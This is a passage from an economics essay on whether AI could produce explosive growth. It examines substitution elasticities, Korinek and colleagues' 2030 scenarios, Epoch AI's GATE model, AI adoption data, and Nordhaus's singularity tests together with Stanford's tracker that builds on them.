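Suppose that capital becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to labour, that σ across tasks is 0.3, and that labour receives 60 percent of income. If machines take over no new tasks, capital per worker rises by 3 percent. If they also take over tasks that employed 2 percent of workers, firms need 2 percent less labour and a further 3 percent more capital, so capital per worker rises by 8 percent in total. An economist would then measure a capital-labour elasticity of 0.8.

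Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3 because most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Their reasoning is sound within their model, but it gives only an upper limit on the elasticity between tasks. If Jerbashian's estimates are right, the true value is well below that limit.

The choice between 0.3 and 0.5 may look like a detail, as both are well below one. In Jones and Tonetti's model it can decide whether growth eventually explodes, which happens if Φ is above one. Their approximation, with the values they use for the historical pattern, is

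$$\Phi \approx \frac{0.5 + 1.7/(1-\sigma)}{3}$$

Here 0.5 percent is the rate at which people improve at their tasks, 1.7 percent is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and 3 percent is output growth. Φ is just under one when σ is 0.3, and rises to 1.3 when σ is 0.5 and nothing else changes. None of the studies of occupations is precise enough to distinguish a σ of 0.3 from one of 0.5.

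Trammell doubts that work divides naturally into tasks. In his interview with Epoch AI, he recalls an example from Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI, who had to send him an email and then discuss it with him on a video call. A language model could have written the email faster, but she would then have had to learn the model's terminology before the call, so it was quicker to write the email herself. AI would have saved her no work unless it could do both tasks, in which case it would have saved her all of it. If many jobs are like this, the gains from AI will come later and more suddenly than a task-based model predicts.

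### Goods in demand

Nordhaus used US consumer spending to estimate the elasticity of substitution between information goods and other goods, but this elasticity may not be constant. Trammell argues that as goods become abundant, their share of spending rises and then falls. If he is right, the elasticity is above one while a good is new and below one once people have nearly all they want of it. An elasticity above one today is therefore weak evidence that people will keep spending heavily on what AI produces.

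### Whether the old estimates apply to AI

The example of cheaper capital also shows why the capital-labour elasticity could change. If the same 10 percent fall in the price of capital had led machines to take over tasks employing 4 percent of workers, the measured elasticity would have been 1.3, with σ across tasks still at 0.3. The capital-labour elasticity depends on how many tasks are close to the point where a machine becomes cheaper than a worker. Estimates below one suggest that earlier price falls brought only a few tasks to that point at a time. AI could bring many tasks there at once, which could not have been predicted from estimates made in the 1990s.

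An elasticity across tasks below one does not rule out explosive growth either. It makes the unautomated tasks a bottleneck, but only until machines can do those tasks too. In Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation, income becomes infinite even with σ at 0.3, and Farboodi and colleagues get the same result for strong complements.

In their model, a low elasticity across tasks even makes full automation more likely, because data about a task comes from doing it. If tasks are complements, the economy has to keep doing the ones that machines are bad at, so it keeps producing the data from which machines learn them. If tasks are close substitutes, firms shift towards what machines already do well, and some tasks may never generate enough data. In the version with a fixed stock of capital and no sharing of data between tasks, automation becomes complete if

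$$\sigma \le \frac{1}{\eta}$$

where $\eta$ measures how strongly extra data improves machines. If η is 0.5, for example, the limit is 2, so any economy whose tasks are complements ends up fully automated. Wages then stop growing in the long run, whereas they can rise without limit if automation stays partial. The same weak links that protect workers at first also lead them to train their replacements.

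Economists who expect slow growth reply that every important technology has looked general and then met weak links. Jones and Tonetti call AI the latest form of centuries-old automation, which runs from threshing machines to the software that replaced typists and travel agents. The computer is the strongest example. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, and Simon expected that computers could one day do anything a man can do. Yet the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in US manufacturing is slightly lower than it was in 1970.

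This is a serious reply because the data already cover half a century of computer use, but it is more convincing for some elasticities than for others. How well one task can make up for another depends mainly on what people want to produce. A hospital needs both diagnosis and nursing, whoever or whatever provides them, so past estimates of substitution between tasks should still be a reasonable guide. But how readily capital replaces labour depends on what machines can do, which AI might change.

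### Measuring it for AI

Changes in spending would be the most direct evidence on the elasticity across tasks. In the model that Korinek and colleagues use, spending on a task, relative to spending on other tasks, changes in proportion to its relative cost raised to the power $1-\sigma$. Suppose AI makes translation 90 percent cheaper:

| σ across tasks | Relative spending on translation afterwards |
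|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20% of its old level |
| 0.5 | 32% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 316% |

These outcomes are far enough apart for even rough data to distinguish them, but the data would have to cover all customer spending on translation, including spending on AI. Existing studies mostly measure demand for human work. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand for skills such as writing and translation fell by 20 to 50 percent on online freelance platforms. This is good evidence that AI can replace people within those tasks, but it doesn't show whether total spending on translation has risen or fallen, and so whether σ is above or below one.

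Economists could estimate the elasticity between AI and labour by adapting Raval's comparison of plants in places with different wages. AI companies charge much the same price everywhere, while wages vary widely between cities. If firms in high-wage cities use much more AI per worker than similar firms elsewhere, the elasticity is high.

National totals are less useful because they cannot separate the effect of cheaper hardware from the effect of more capable AI models. Luduvice and Pinheiro find that the price of AI hardware, adjusted for quality, fell by about 27 percent a year between 2013 and 2024. In their data, the US stock of AI capital, measured in constant dollars, grew from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024. At that average rate of decline, the price fell by 85 percent over those six years while the stock grew 42-fold, which naively implies an elasticity of about 2. But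 firms would have bought many of those chips even if the price had not fallen, because AI models had become able to do more. A comparison of firms that use the same models but pay different wages could separate the two effects.

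## How much work is automated, and how fast: one model, three outcomes

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek and colleagues run one model three times, with modest, substantial and extreme assumptions about how much work AI takes over by 2030. They keep the elasticity of substitution across tasks at 0.5 in every run, yet growth can be 2.4 percent a year or 15.4 percent, depending on how much work is automated. They assign no probabilities to the scenarios and write that none can be ruled out today.

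The Anthropic Institute, which published the paper in September 2026, is part of a company that sells AI, and some of the paper's inputs come from records of how people use the company's model, Claude. But the scenarios start from productivity gains of 35 to 57 percent, much lower than the estimate from conversations with Claude, which suggested that AI makes people about five times as productive on a task.

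Acemoglu, Moll and Tonetti were among the economists who commented on a draft. According to Anthropic's web page for the paper, *What will our economic future look like?*, some reviewers saw the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understates what the data already show.

### What the scenarios assume

In the model, each task consists of many instances. If the task is reviewing contracts, for example, each contract is an instance. AI may be able to review contracts long before firms use it for most of them, so the model has separate inputs for what AI can do and how widely people use it. The last column comes from a survey of US adults.

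| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 | Median US adult, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human work that AI can affect ($m$) | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 44% |
| Diffusion: share of that work actually done with AI ($d$) | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Share of all human work done with AI ($m \times d$) | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% | 18% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% | 55% |
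| Share of AI use in which AI replaces the worker ($\psi$) | Not given | 50% | 75% | 90% | 47% |
| New human tasks per automated task ($\rho$) | Not given | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | Not asked |

To get from 1.4 percent to these values by the start of 2030, the share of work done with AI has to double every 28 months in the modest scenario, every 14 months in the substantial one and every nine or ten months in the extreme one.

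In the substantial scenario, AI automates about 2.4 percent of the remaining human work each year, a little more than the pace Jones and Tonetti estimate for all machines since 1950. The extreme scenario requires almost 9 percent a year. The two papers define tasks differently, so this comparison is rough.

### What the model gives

| Result at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Median US adult |
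|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% | +8.6% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% | 5.3% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% | Not given |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% | +13.5% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% | 57.2% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% | +2.6% |
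| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 4.6% |

The TFP gain follows from Hulten's theorem, as in Acemoglu's calculation. In the substantial scenario, it is roughly the product of the labour share, $m$, $d$ and the gain $a$, measured as a logarithm. This gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent.

GDP rises by more than twice as much as TFP, because firms buy machines to do the automated work and the displaced workers move to other tasks. If the cost of capital stayed the same, output per worker would rise by approximately

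$$\Delta \ln \frac{Y}{L} \approx m d\,\big[\,a\,(1-(1-\sigma)\psi) + (1-\rho)\psi\,\big]$$

The first term in the brackets is the gain from doing tasks more cheaply, and the second comes from shifting tasks from labour to capital. In the extreme scenario, the second is twice as large as the first. This shift also lowers labour's share of income, because the whole wage bill for an automated task goes to the owners of capital, however small the saving.

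In the extreme scenario, total labour income is about what it would have been without AI, so nearly all the extra GDP goes to the owners of capital. Compared with a world without AI, wages are 11.5 percent lower in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) and 34 percent higher in all others. The model leaves out demand for the extra output, although sufficient demand is one of Moll and Imas's five conditions for double-digit growth.

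### Which assumptions produce the range

Korinek and colleagues don't break down the gap by input, but a breakdown can be calculated from their equations. The next table changes one input at a time, using the version of their model with full employment and no extra research. In this version, the extreme scenario raises GDP by 43 percent. Unemployment and the difficulty of changing occupations reduce this to the published 32 percent.

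| Input changed | GDP gain in the modest scenario, with this input at its extreme value | GDP gain in the extreme scenario, with this input at its modest value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 43% |
| What AI can affect | 4.1% | 14% |
| Diffusion | 4.9% | 12% |
| Both of the above | 13% | 4.5% |
| Productivity gain | 2.7% | 31% |
| Share automated | 2.1% | 33% |
| New human tasks | 2.4% | 26% |

AI's capabilities and adoption affect GDP far more than the model's other three inputs. If AI does only 4 percent of human work, GDP rises by less than 5 percent, even with those three inputs at their extreme values.

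The elasticity of substitution across tasks, σ, hardly affects these results. The gain in the extreme scenario is 42 percent when σ is 0.3 and 46 percent when it is 0.75. Weak links matter little because AI at most slightly more than doubles productivity on a task in these scenarios. Economists who disagree about σ could therefore still agree on a forecast for 2030 if they agreed on how much work AI would be doing.

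The rate at which the productivity gain rises is one of the less important inputs, but some experimental evidence on it exists. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) tested people on consulting, data analysis and management tasks and found that each year of progress in the best models cut the time a task takes by 8 percent. On the paper's logarithmic scale that is 0.083 a year, close to the 0.10 in the extreme scenario and three times the 0.028 in the substantial one.

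Whether AI replaces workers or assists them may matter more over longer periods. RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* compares an economy of autonomous AI agents with one that limits AI to tools. The economy with agents grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average and is nearly four times as large by 2045. The median difference is 2.6 points, so some simulations with very fast growth pull up the average.

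### What the public expects

The last column of the first two tables is based on an August 2026 survey by the polling company Morning Consult. The survey asked 10,980 US adults about the model's inputs, not about GDP. Respondents said when they thought AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery, and how much people would use it. Korinek and colleagues then ran the model on each person's answers.

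The median result is close to the substantial scenario, but opinions vary widely. The middle half of respondents put the GDP gain between 3 and 19 percent. Thirty-nine percent expect AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, while 40 percent think it never will. About 30 percent think AI saves no time even on tasks that suit it.

The eight tasks probably exaggerate how much work people expect AI to be able to do. Based on the task list, the median worker in a cognitive occupation expects AI to be capable of 71 percent of cognitive work by 2030. When the same group was asked about their own working hours, the median answer was 27 percent. With 27 percent and the median answers to the other questions, the model's GDP gain falls from about 10 percent to about 4 percent.

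### Why research adds so little

Even in the extreme scenario, extra research makes the stock of ideas only 0.6 percent larger by 2030. Research spending is a share of GDP, so when AI raises GDP by 32 percent, research spending rises by 32 percent too. That raises the annual growth of ideas from 1.67 percent to 2.02 percent. If the extra spending continued, the stock of ideas would end up about 10 percent larger, but this would take decades.

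The model lacks the feedback loop that a singularity needs. Korinek and colleagues set the path of AI's abilities in advance, so new ideas make workers more productive but never improve AI or automate another task. They say that the model therefore cannot produce a research-driven explosion, and that their estimate of the research effect is likely a lower bound.

The small effect is therefore weak evidence against the research explosion. Anthropic writes that the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. So automated AI research may make the extreme inputs possible, even though the equations don't include it.

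In this model, AI can take over only cognitive work, which also limits how long fast growth can last. If AI did all the work in cognitive occupations, with the extreme scenario's gain on each task, GDP would level off at a little over twice what it would be without AI. It would reach that level after about four more years of 15 percent growth. After that, growth could stay fast only if AI kept getting more productive or robots took over physical work.

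### GATE

Epoch AI's GATE model reaches very fast growth much more easily. Its technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a loop that starts with investment in chips and in hardware and software research. The resulting computing power trains AI systems that can do more tasks and runs more copies of them as "digital workers". These workers raise output, and some of the extra output pays for more chips.

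In GATE, a task counts as automated once AI is able to do it. The right comparison with the extreme scenario is therefore the 50 percent of work that AI can affect, not the 30 percent it does. At that level, growth in GATE is approaching 30 percent a year, about twice as fast as in the extreme scenario. Several assumptions are responsible:

- **Immediate use.** Once AI can do a task, the economy uses it wherever that pays. There is no separate delay while firms adopt it.
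- **One kind of task.** GATE doesn't distinguish physical from cognitive work, and enough computing power eventually automates everything.
- **Unlimited digital workers.** Their number on each task can keep growing with computing power, so there is no fixed limit on the productivity gain.
- **Ideal investment.** A planner chooses investment to maximise people's long-run welfare. For 2025 the planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI, about a quarter of world output.
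- **No scarce resources.** On the default settings, land and natural resources play no part in production.

Epoch AI concedes that the default results are too aggressive, including 23 percent growth in 2027, which it considers extremely unlikely. It also can't fully explain why the ideal investment is so far above actual investment. The whole $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate project is a fiftieth of what the planner would have spent in one year.

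GATE has three optional settings that slow growth: developers receive only part of the benefit of their research, investors are unsure how much AI will automate, and displaced workers cannot change tasks. With all three switched on, growth is still 12 percent when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and it becomes explosive near full automation.

This result is less robust than it sounds, because full automation is always possible in the simulated world, even though investors may doubt it. The settings change how soon the economy reaches full automation and how fast it grows on the way. GATE's assumptions are conservative in one important respect, because they hold TFP constant and so leave out any effect of AI on research outside AI itself.

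### How quickly firms are using AI

Writing in AI Frontiers in May 2026, Anton Shenk compared published forecasts and traced their disagreement to three questions: which tasks AI can do, whether institutions will let firms use it, and whether it can automate innovation. He thought the sceptics were "winning on points". Census Bureau data showed that fewer than 10 percent of firms in most sectors used AI. A hospital that wants AI to read scans has to deal with device regulation, malpractice liability and insurance codes, however good the software is.

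Other measures are higher but don't show a surge. *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026) cites figures from Ramp, which tracks business spending on AI tools, showing that 56.1 percent of businesses paid for AI in August 2026, up just 0.4 percentage points in a month. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* cites one survey of workers in which AI use at work fell and two in which it rose towards 50 percent. US firms expect to use little more AI than they do already.

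These figures are a poor guide to which scenario is under way. A firm counts as a user whether it uses AI for one email a week or for half its work. If over half of businesses already pay for AI, that share can't double, while the extreme scenario requires work done with AI to rise about twentyfold. Nearly all of the increase would have to come from heavier use by firms that already have it.

There is little sign of that yet outside programming. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, told Nolan that apart from coding agents, AI companies have no product that makes most office workers much more productive. Monthly AI spending per employee fell from $7,976 to $7,205 among the heaviest-spending 1 percent of firms. This is weak evidence, since the sample is small, August is a slow month and AI is getting cheaper.

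Shenk suggests watching wages instead. He argues that if copywriters' pay falls while nurses, teachers and tradespeople stay valuable, Acemoglu is right that AI can do only the easy tasks. But pay also falls for office workers and rises for electricians in the extreme scenario, which has 15 percent growth. Shenk's other proposal, to check whether AI adoption accelerates in regulated sectors such as health care, would distinguish the scenarios better.

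### Physical work

Korinek and colleagues leave out advances in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030. Their results imply that the economy could grow very fast for a few years without robots. Cognitive occupations employ 62 percent of US workers, and automating about half of their work is enough to produce the extreme scenario.

But some of these "cognitive" jobs also involve physical work. The group includes nurses, teachers and sales staff, and in the extreme scenario AI can do 80 percent of the group's work by 2030. Anthropic uses the example of a nurse, who can have AI draft discharge instructions but still has to bathe patients. Robots were still struggling with simple chores when Shenk wrote, so 80 percent looks too high.

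Robots matter even more to GATE's forecasts, because its path to full automation includes all physical work. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model does not represent the robotics this would require. More computing power may produce better software for robots, but the robots themselves still have to be built.

### Chips, power and other capital

There is little sign that a shortage of computing power is holding back business use today. Ramp's data show the price of a million tokens (the chunks of text that AI models process) falling from about $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 by September, and many firms choose cheaper models because those models are good enough. But this doesn't show that suppliers could support twenty times as much use.

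Electricity plays little part in either model. Korinek and colleagues treat computers, buildings and power stations as a single kind of capital. GATE caps computing based on how much heat the Earth can shed, but the cap equals roughly 800,000 Nvidia H100 chips per person alive. The time it takes to build chip factories and data centres is included only as a general cost of expanding quickly.

The amount of capital required is a more serious problem for the extreme scenario. By 2030 the US capital stock has to be 56 percent larger than it would have been without AI. At the model's ratio of capital to output, that is about $66 trillion of extra capital in three and a half years, or $19 trillion a year on top of ordinary investment, in an economy that produces a little over $30 trillion a year.

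Korinek and colleagues admit that they let capital respond more strongly than past saving rates imply. They argue that automated office work mostly needs computers, which investors around the world can finance and firms can install within a year or two. When they make capital much less responsive, the GDP gain in the extreme scenario falls from 32 to 21 percent, and the average wage ends up 9 percent below its no-AI path instead of 10 percent above it. Even then, the scenario requires about $11 trillion of extra investment a year.

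## Tests for an approaching singularity in national accounts

On the extreme path that Korinek and colleagues describe, labour's share of income would fall by about 15 percentage points in under four years, which would be easy to see in official statistics. A slower approach to a singularity would be harder to notice. In a 2015 working paper, Nordhaus therefore worked out what his models imply for figures that US agencies already publish, so that economists could keep a "running scoreboard".

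The paper contains seven tests, one about what people buy and six about how firms produce. Five of the seven gave evidence against a singularity. Simple extrapolation of the other two put it at least about a century away.

### Spending on goods that get cheaper

In Nordhaus's spending model, growth rises only if people spend a larger share of their income on goods that get cheaper. To see whether they do, he took US data on 89 categories of consumption since 1929 and estimated

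$$\Delta \ln(\text{spending}_i) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\, \Delta \ln\!\left(\frac{\text{price}_i}{\text{average price}}\right)$$

If the elasticity of substitution between goods is a constant $\sigma$, then $\beta_1$ equals $1-\sigma$. When $\beta_1$ is positive, goods take a smaller share of spending as they get cheaper.

The estimate for 1929 to 2012 was 0.44, which corresponds to a σ of 0.56, so Nordhaus counted the test as failed. The estimate for 1990 to 2013 was −0.17, or a σ of 1.17. A negative sign is the right one for faster growth, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. Information technology also showed no consistent pattern. Internet access got cheaper and gained share quickly, while video equipment got cheaper even faster and lost share.

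In a group of industries with reliable price data, shifts in spending lowered consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year, and most of that came from petrol.

### Six tests of production

The most obvious sign of a singularity would be faster productivity growth, but that could have other causes. Nordhaus's other five tests are for side effects of the process in his model, in which information capital improves quickly and replaces labour.

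If a singularity is approaching, capital's share of income should rise. As computers and software spread through the economy, the average price of capital should fall faster and faster relative to wages, until it falls as fast as the price of computers. The capital stock, adjusted for quality, should grow faster than output, and information capital should make up more and more of it. Wage growth should also speed up.

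These were the results in the 2015 paper:

| What should happen | What happened in the United States | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TFP growth rises | It averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, with a slight downward trend | Failed |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | It rose about 0.2 points a year after 1990 and nearly 0.5 after 2000 | Passed |
| Capital prices fall ever faster relative to wages | They fell 1.4% a year in 1960–1990, 1.5% in 1990–2000 and 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Failed |
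| Capital grows much faster than output | The ratio of capital to output fell by 0.5%, 1.2% and 0.2% a year in the same periods | Failed |
| Information capital rises towards 100% of all capital | It was 4.6% of the total in 1960, 9.1% in 1990 and 10.1% in 2012 | Passed |
| Wage growth rises | Real pay grew 1.8% a year in 1960–1990, 2.0% in 1990–2000 and 1.1% in 2000–2013 | Failed |

Information capital here includes information-processing equipment and intellectual property, mainly software and research. The share of information-processing equipment in the capital stock fell from 4.5 percent in 1990 to 3.7 percent in 2012, which surprised Nordhaus. The stock of computers grew faster than output but was too small to raise the overall ratio of capital to output.

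The evidence was less one-sided than five failures in seven tests suggests. The two tests that passed were those of the two shares, which Nordhaus thought were perhaps the most useful because they compare dollar amounts and so depend little on how well statisticians adjust prices for quality.

The failures may mean that no singularity is coming soon, or that one is coming by a different route from the one Nordhaus modelled. In *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson found that four of the six predictions had the wrong sign and concluded that this particular model had failed. He still thought it set a good standard, and asked whether anyone could find a simple singularity model that fitted the data better.

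### Where the date of 2100 comes from

In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80 percent. He therefore asked when the actual share would get there if it kept rising by 0.47 points a year, his estimate for the whole economy since 2000. With a share of about 39 percent in 2013, the calculation is

$$39 + 0.47 \times 87 \approx 80$$

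and 87 years after 2013 is 2100. Nordhaus gave a margin of 20 years either way, depending on which years he used to estimate the trend. That is too narrow. At the 0.2 points a year he found for the period since 1990, the share would not reach 80 percent until about 2220.

More recent data barely change the date. In the non-farm business sector, labour's share was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, leaving 47.2 percent for everything else. Nordhaus estimated that the capital share in that sector was rising by 0.42 percentage points a year. At that pace, it would reach 80 percent around 2104.

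But even if his model is right, a straight line overestimates how long the rise will take, because capital's share rises faster as growth picks up. In a simulation like his, with 25 percent saving and 5 percent depreciation, the share takes about 45 years to go from 39 to 80 percent. Extrapolating in a straight line from the previous 13 years gives about 65 years.

The model also does not match the data. Growth in that simulation is already above 5 percent a year when capital's share is 39 percent, far faster than the US economy has grown. The capital in the model is information capital, while the share that Nordhaus extrapolated also includes income from buildings, trucks and factory machines.

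Jerbashian's data allow a closer match. Information capital received 9.5 percent of US income in 1997 and 9.9 percent in 2020. At that pace, its share would take about 4,000 years to reach 80 percent. This calculation shows how little the 2100 date depends on information technology, though it is not a forecast.

The other successful test has a similar weakness. Information capital's share of the capital stock grew by about 1.5 percent a year between 1960 and 2012, which would bring it to 80 percent around 2150. But most of that growth happened before 1990, and at the pace of 1990 to 2012, the share would take more than 400 years to reach 80 percent.

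### How the list changed

In a revised draft of January 2017, Nordhaus took the spending test off the main list, since even the most favourable shift in spending can't produce a singularity. He also dropped the tests of capital prices and wages, and added two others. Of the six tests on the new list, he rated four negative or ambiguous and two weakly positive. He kept the estimate of 0.47 points a year and the date of 2100.

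One of the new tests is whether the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one. Nordhaus's estimates for 1948 to 2014 ranged from 0.66 to 1.12, depending on his assumptions about technology, so he called this test ambiguous.

The other new test is for a productivity boom missing from official statistics. Hal Varian, then chief economist at Google, had argued that the statistics miss an explosion of productivity in Silicon Valley. Nordhaus reasoned that if statisticians underestimated how fast computers were improving, the missing progress would show up in the industries that use them. An airline that used better software to fill more seats would seem to produce more from the same inputs, and its measured TFP would jump.

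William Nordhaus's "Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?" examines detailed industries from 1987 to 2014. Only computers and electronics stood out, with total factor productivity growing 8 percent a year. Nordhaus found no general acceleration in other industries.

That reasoning covers technology that businesses buy, but not what consumers buy. Consumers' purchases of information technology come to about 2.5 percent of GDP. Nordhaus wrote that if statisticians missed improvements of 10 percent a year in these goods, they would understate productivity growth by 0.025 percentage points a year, which he thought negligible. This is an arithmetic slip, and it appears in both drafts. The correct figure is 0.25 points, which is large next to TFP growth of about 1 percent but nowhere near a singularity. He also regarded 10 percent as an upper limit.

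The article was published in a journal in 2021 with the same six subjects as the 2017 draft. Nordhaus calls his conclusion tentative in the opening pages but says the tests "can give early warning signs" (reproduced in climateerinvest, *Professor Nordhaus*, 2024).

### Stanford's successor

In June 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab began publishing a set of indicators based partly on Nordhaus's list. Brynjolfsson, Trammell and Connacher Murphy run the project. They first called it the Takeoff Tracker and soon renamed it. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Transformation Tracker* (2026) has twelve indicators, with these readings on 1 July 2026:

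| Indicator | Origin | Evidence of transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of income | Nordhaus | Strong |
| Software and research as a share of business capital | Nordhaus | Strong |
| Information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment | Nordhaus | Mild |
| Software as a share of software and research | Nordhaus | Mild |
| TFP growth | Nordhaus | Neutral |
| Labour productivity growth | Added | Neutral |
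| Output growth | Added | Neutral |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Added | Mild |
| Growth of electricity generation | Added | Mild |
| Growth of primary energy use | Added | Neutral |
| Capital's share of electronics, including suppliers | Added | Neutral |
| Highest such share in any industry | Added | Neutral |

The team saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

The tracker keeps three of the six tests on the 2021 list and splits the information capital test into three indicators. The team left out the elasticity of substitution because timely estimates are hard to produce and interpret. They also left out unmeasured productivity because nobody regularly publishes estimates of it, but they plan to add it using the Lab's measure of the benefits people get from free digital goods.

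They drop the capital-output ratio because they think Nordhaus may have been wrong about which way it would move. He expected capital to outgrow output, which would raise the ratio, but they expect that in an economy run by machines, each unit of capital would eventually produce more and more, so the ratio would fall.

In Nordhaus's own model, the ratio of capital to output can rise or fall, depending on how one counts capital. As capital's share of income goes from 40 to 80 percent, the quality-adjusted stock grows about 32 times as much as output. But if every machine counts equally regardless of quality, the ratio falls by more than half in the simulation with 25 percent saving. Official statistics adjust for quality incompletely, so they could show either result. The Stanford team was right to drop the test, and the test's failure in 2015 was weaker evidence against a singularity than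 it seemed.

The two shares that include suppliers are the most original additions. Suppose a manufacturer sells a circuit board for $100, of which $40 goes to the owners of its capital, $20 to its workers and $40 to suppliers. If the suppliers pay half of what they receive to capital, capital's total share is 60 percent. The calculation traces every dollar down the supply chain in this way.

A share of 100 percent would mean that machines were making the product, its parts and the equipment used to produce them without any human labour. This measure would detect a case that Nordhaus's test could miss, in which robots build robots but workers keep their share of total income, as in Trammell and Korinek's economy. So far there is no sign of this. The electronics share has been flat or slightly falling, and the highest share in any industry is below the peak it reached earlier this century.

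The new energy indicators rest on the assumption that a rapidly growing stock of machines would need much more power, even if each machine used it more efficiently. The interest-rate indicator depends on what people expect as well as what has already happened.

### How a reading becomes evidence

The Stanford team fits a straight-line trend to each indicator, usually from 1997 to 2019, and measures how far and for how long the indicator tends to stray from it. They then simulate many paths after 2019, assuming the indicator had stayed around its 2010 level. They count the latest one-year average as strong evidence of a transformation if it is higher than 95 percent of the simulated values, mild evidence if it is between the 80th and 95th percentiles, and evidence against a transformation if it is in the bottom 20 percent.

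By this standard, an indicator that had not changed since 2010 would still have a 20 percent chance of showing mild or strong evidence. If none of the twelve indicators had changed, we would expect two or three false positives, but the tracker shows six positive readings. If the indicators were independent, six or more would occur by chance only about 2 percent of the time. The true probability is higher because they are not independent; three describe information capital and two describe energy. Still, the economy has probably changed in some of these ways since 2010.

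The categories also make small movements look large. In June, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker, then called the *Takeoff Tracker*, had two strong indicators, three mild and seven neutral. In July, only the real interest rate changed category, from neutral to mild. The accompanying note was the same in both months and described rates as elevated but not decisively outside their historical range.

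### Trends older than modern AI

The choice of 2010 as the baseline strongly affects the results. For example, a share that rises by 0.4 points every year will be 6.4 points above its 2010 level by 2026. If it normally strays from its trend by only a point or two, the tracker will class the rise as strong evidence, even though its pace did not change when ChatGPT appeared.

Stanford's notes describe both strong readings, capital's share and the share of software and research, as continuing their historical upward trends. Labour's share has been falling since 2001.

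The Stanford team chose this baseline so that an indicator that had been falling before 2019 would have to return to its earlier level before it counted as evidence, while one that kept rising would also count. Counting a continued rise is defensible, because a singularity that began with ordinary computers would look like a long, steady trend. In Nordhaus's simulation, capital's share rises for decades before growth becomes unusual.

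But a strong reading is then weak evidence about AI in particular. A second classification would compare each indicator with its old trend extended forward, to show whether anything had sped up. Under it, both strong readings would probably become neutral.

Capital's share can also rise for reasons unrelated to machines. Nordhaus counted all income other than workers' pay as capital income, including rent, mineral royalties, depreciation and the earnings of business owners. He treated his estimate as an upper bound, acknowledged that housing or poor measurement might explain much of the increase, and wrote that economists did not understand the causes well. Housing can't explain the whole increase, because the share also rose in the non-farm business sector, which excludes owner-occupied homes.

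Market power is harder to rule out as the cause of a rising capital share. Suppose a firm pays $60 to workers and $40 to the owners of its capital out of every $100 of sales. If it faces less competition and raises its prices by 10 percent without losing customers, workers still get $60, but their share falls to 55 percent and capital's rises to 45, even though the firm has bought no new machines. Nordhaus's test assumes that capital's share of income measures how much capital contributes to production, which is true only if markets are competitive.

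Stanford deals with problems like these by using many indicators, so that one misleading series can't decide the result, and by saying that the indicators "are not necessarily proof". Using many indicators helps here because more market power would not by itself increase electricity generation or the amount of information equipment that firms own. It would raise capital's share in the industries where it occurred, but the two supply-chain indicators have stayed flat.

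### Whether the tests could see a threshold

Extrapolation works badly if growth accelerates on its own. Take again the economy that starts at 2 percent growth and reaches infinite output after 50 years. An economist who measured the current growth rate and its yearly increase, and assumed that the increase would stay the same, would get these forecasts:

| Year | Growth rate | Forecast wait until 20% growth | Actual wait |
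|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 450 years | 45 years |
| 10 | 2.5% | 280 years | 35 years |
| 25 | 4% | 100 years | 20 years |
| 40 | 10% | 10 years | 5 years |

The forecasts are most wrong at the beginning, when a warning would be most useful. A simple extrapolation would therefore give "a century or more" whether an economy was only a few decades from a singularity or was never going to have one.

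If growth takes off only once machines cross a threshold, such as doing nearly every task or all of AI research, the national accounts may show no sign of it until then. Jones and Tonetti's three futures, for example, look alike for 75 years.

One commenter in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, accepted that slow productivity growth and the century-long extrapolations were evidence against a singularity soon, but still thought there was a meaningful chance of one. The commenter also objected that Nordhaus used a small amount of fairly short-term data and a model that relied on strong assumptions about what technological change would look like.

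Nordhaus wrote in 2015 that his conclusion rested on trends to date, and he did not claim to have ruled out a sudden change. He invited people who worried about a singularity to keep repeating the tests. He also expected the decline of human labour to give people enough warning to think about how to organise society afterwards.

How much warning the tests would give depends on the model. The simulation with 25 percent saving gives ample warning, because capital's share passes 50 percent about 25 years before growth passes 20 percent. In the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues, labour's share falls by about 4 percentage points a year until 2030, roughly nine times as fast as the trend Nordhaus found. That fall would be obvious, but growth would reach 15 percent within the same few years. Because the tracker averages each indicator over a year, it would give a warning only when the change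 was already well under way.

The tests are therefore better at showing whether a transformation has begun than at predicting one. A rise in productivity would be the most direct sign that one has begun.

### US productivity in 2025 and 2026

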